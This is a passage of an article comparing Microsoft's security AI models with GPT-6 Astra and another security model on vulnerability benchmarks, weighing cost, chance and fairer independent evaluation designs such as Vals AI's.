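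On those 813 tasks, Microsoft's model solved about 750 and GPT-6 Astra about 744, a gap that could easily be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra was running at reduced effort and might have closed the gap with its full reasoning budget, though that would have made it even more expensive. The result therefore doesn't establish that Microsoft's model is more capable, but it does suggest that the model can match a leading OpenAI model at reduced effort on this kind of work, for a tiny fraction of the cost. The July scores supported only weaker claims, because Microsoft's entry then needed an OpenAI model to get its result.

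Microsoft also reported 40.4% on a second test, WebExploitBench, against 38.4% for another company's security model with the same reasoning budget. TrustList doesn't report the number of tasks, so it is hard to judge whether the two-point difference is meaningful. Microsoft has promised a comparison with one more security model.

A fairer comparison would give every model the same tools and judge it by the same rule. Vals AI, an independent tester, already runs a similar evaluation. It runs every model in the same simple harness and uses vulnerabilities disclosed after the period CyberGym covers, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. To pass, a model must produce an input that crashes the flawed program but not the repaired one. In a separate test of patching, Vals AI checks that the original input no longer crashes the program, then compares the patched program's behaviour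 with that of the maintainers' repaired version on inputs the model hasn't seen.

Outsiders can't enter Microsoft's models in such a test on their own, because Microsoft offers them only inside its security products. Microsoft would have to grant access, or run the evaluation itself and publish the conditions. A test of the models alone would also leave out MDASH, the system customers use. Buyers would therefore need a second comparison in which each company ran its complete system and submitted one answer per task.
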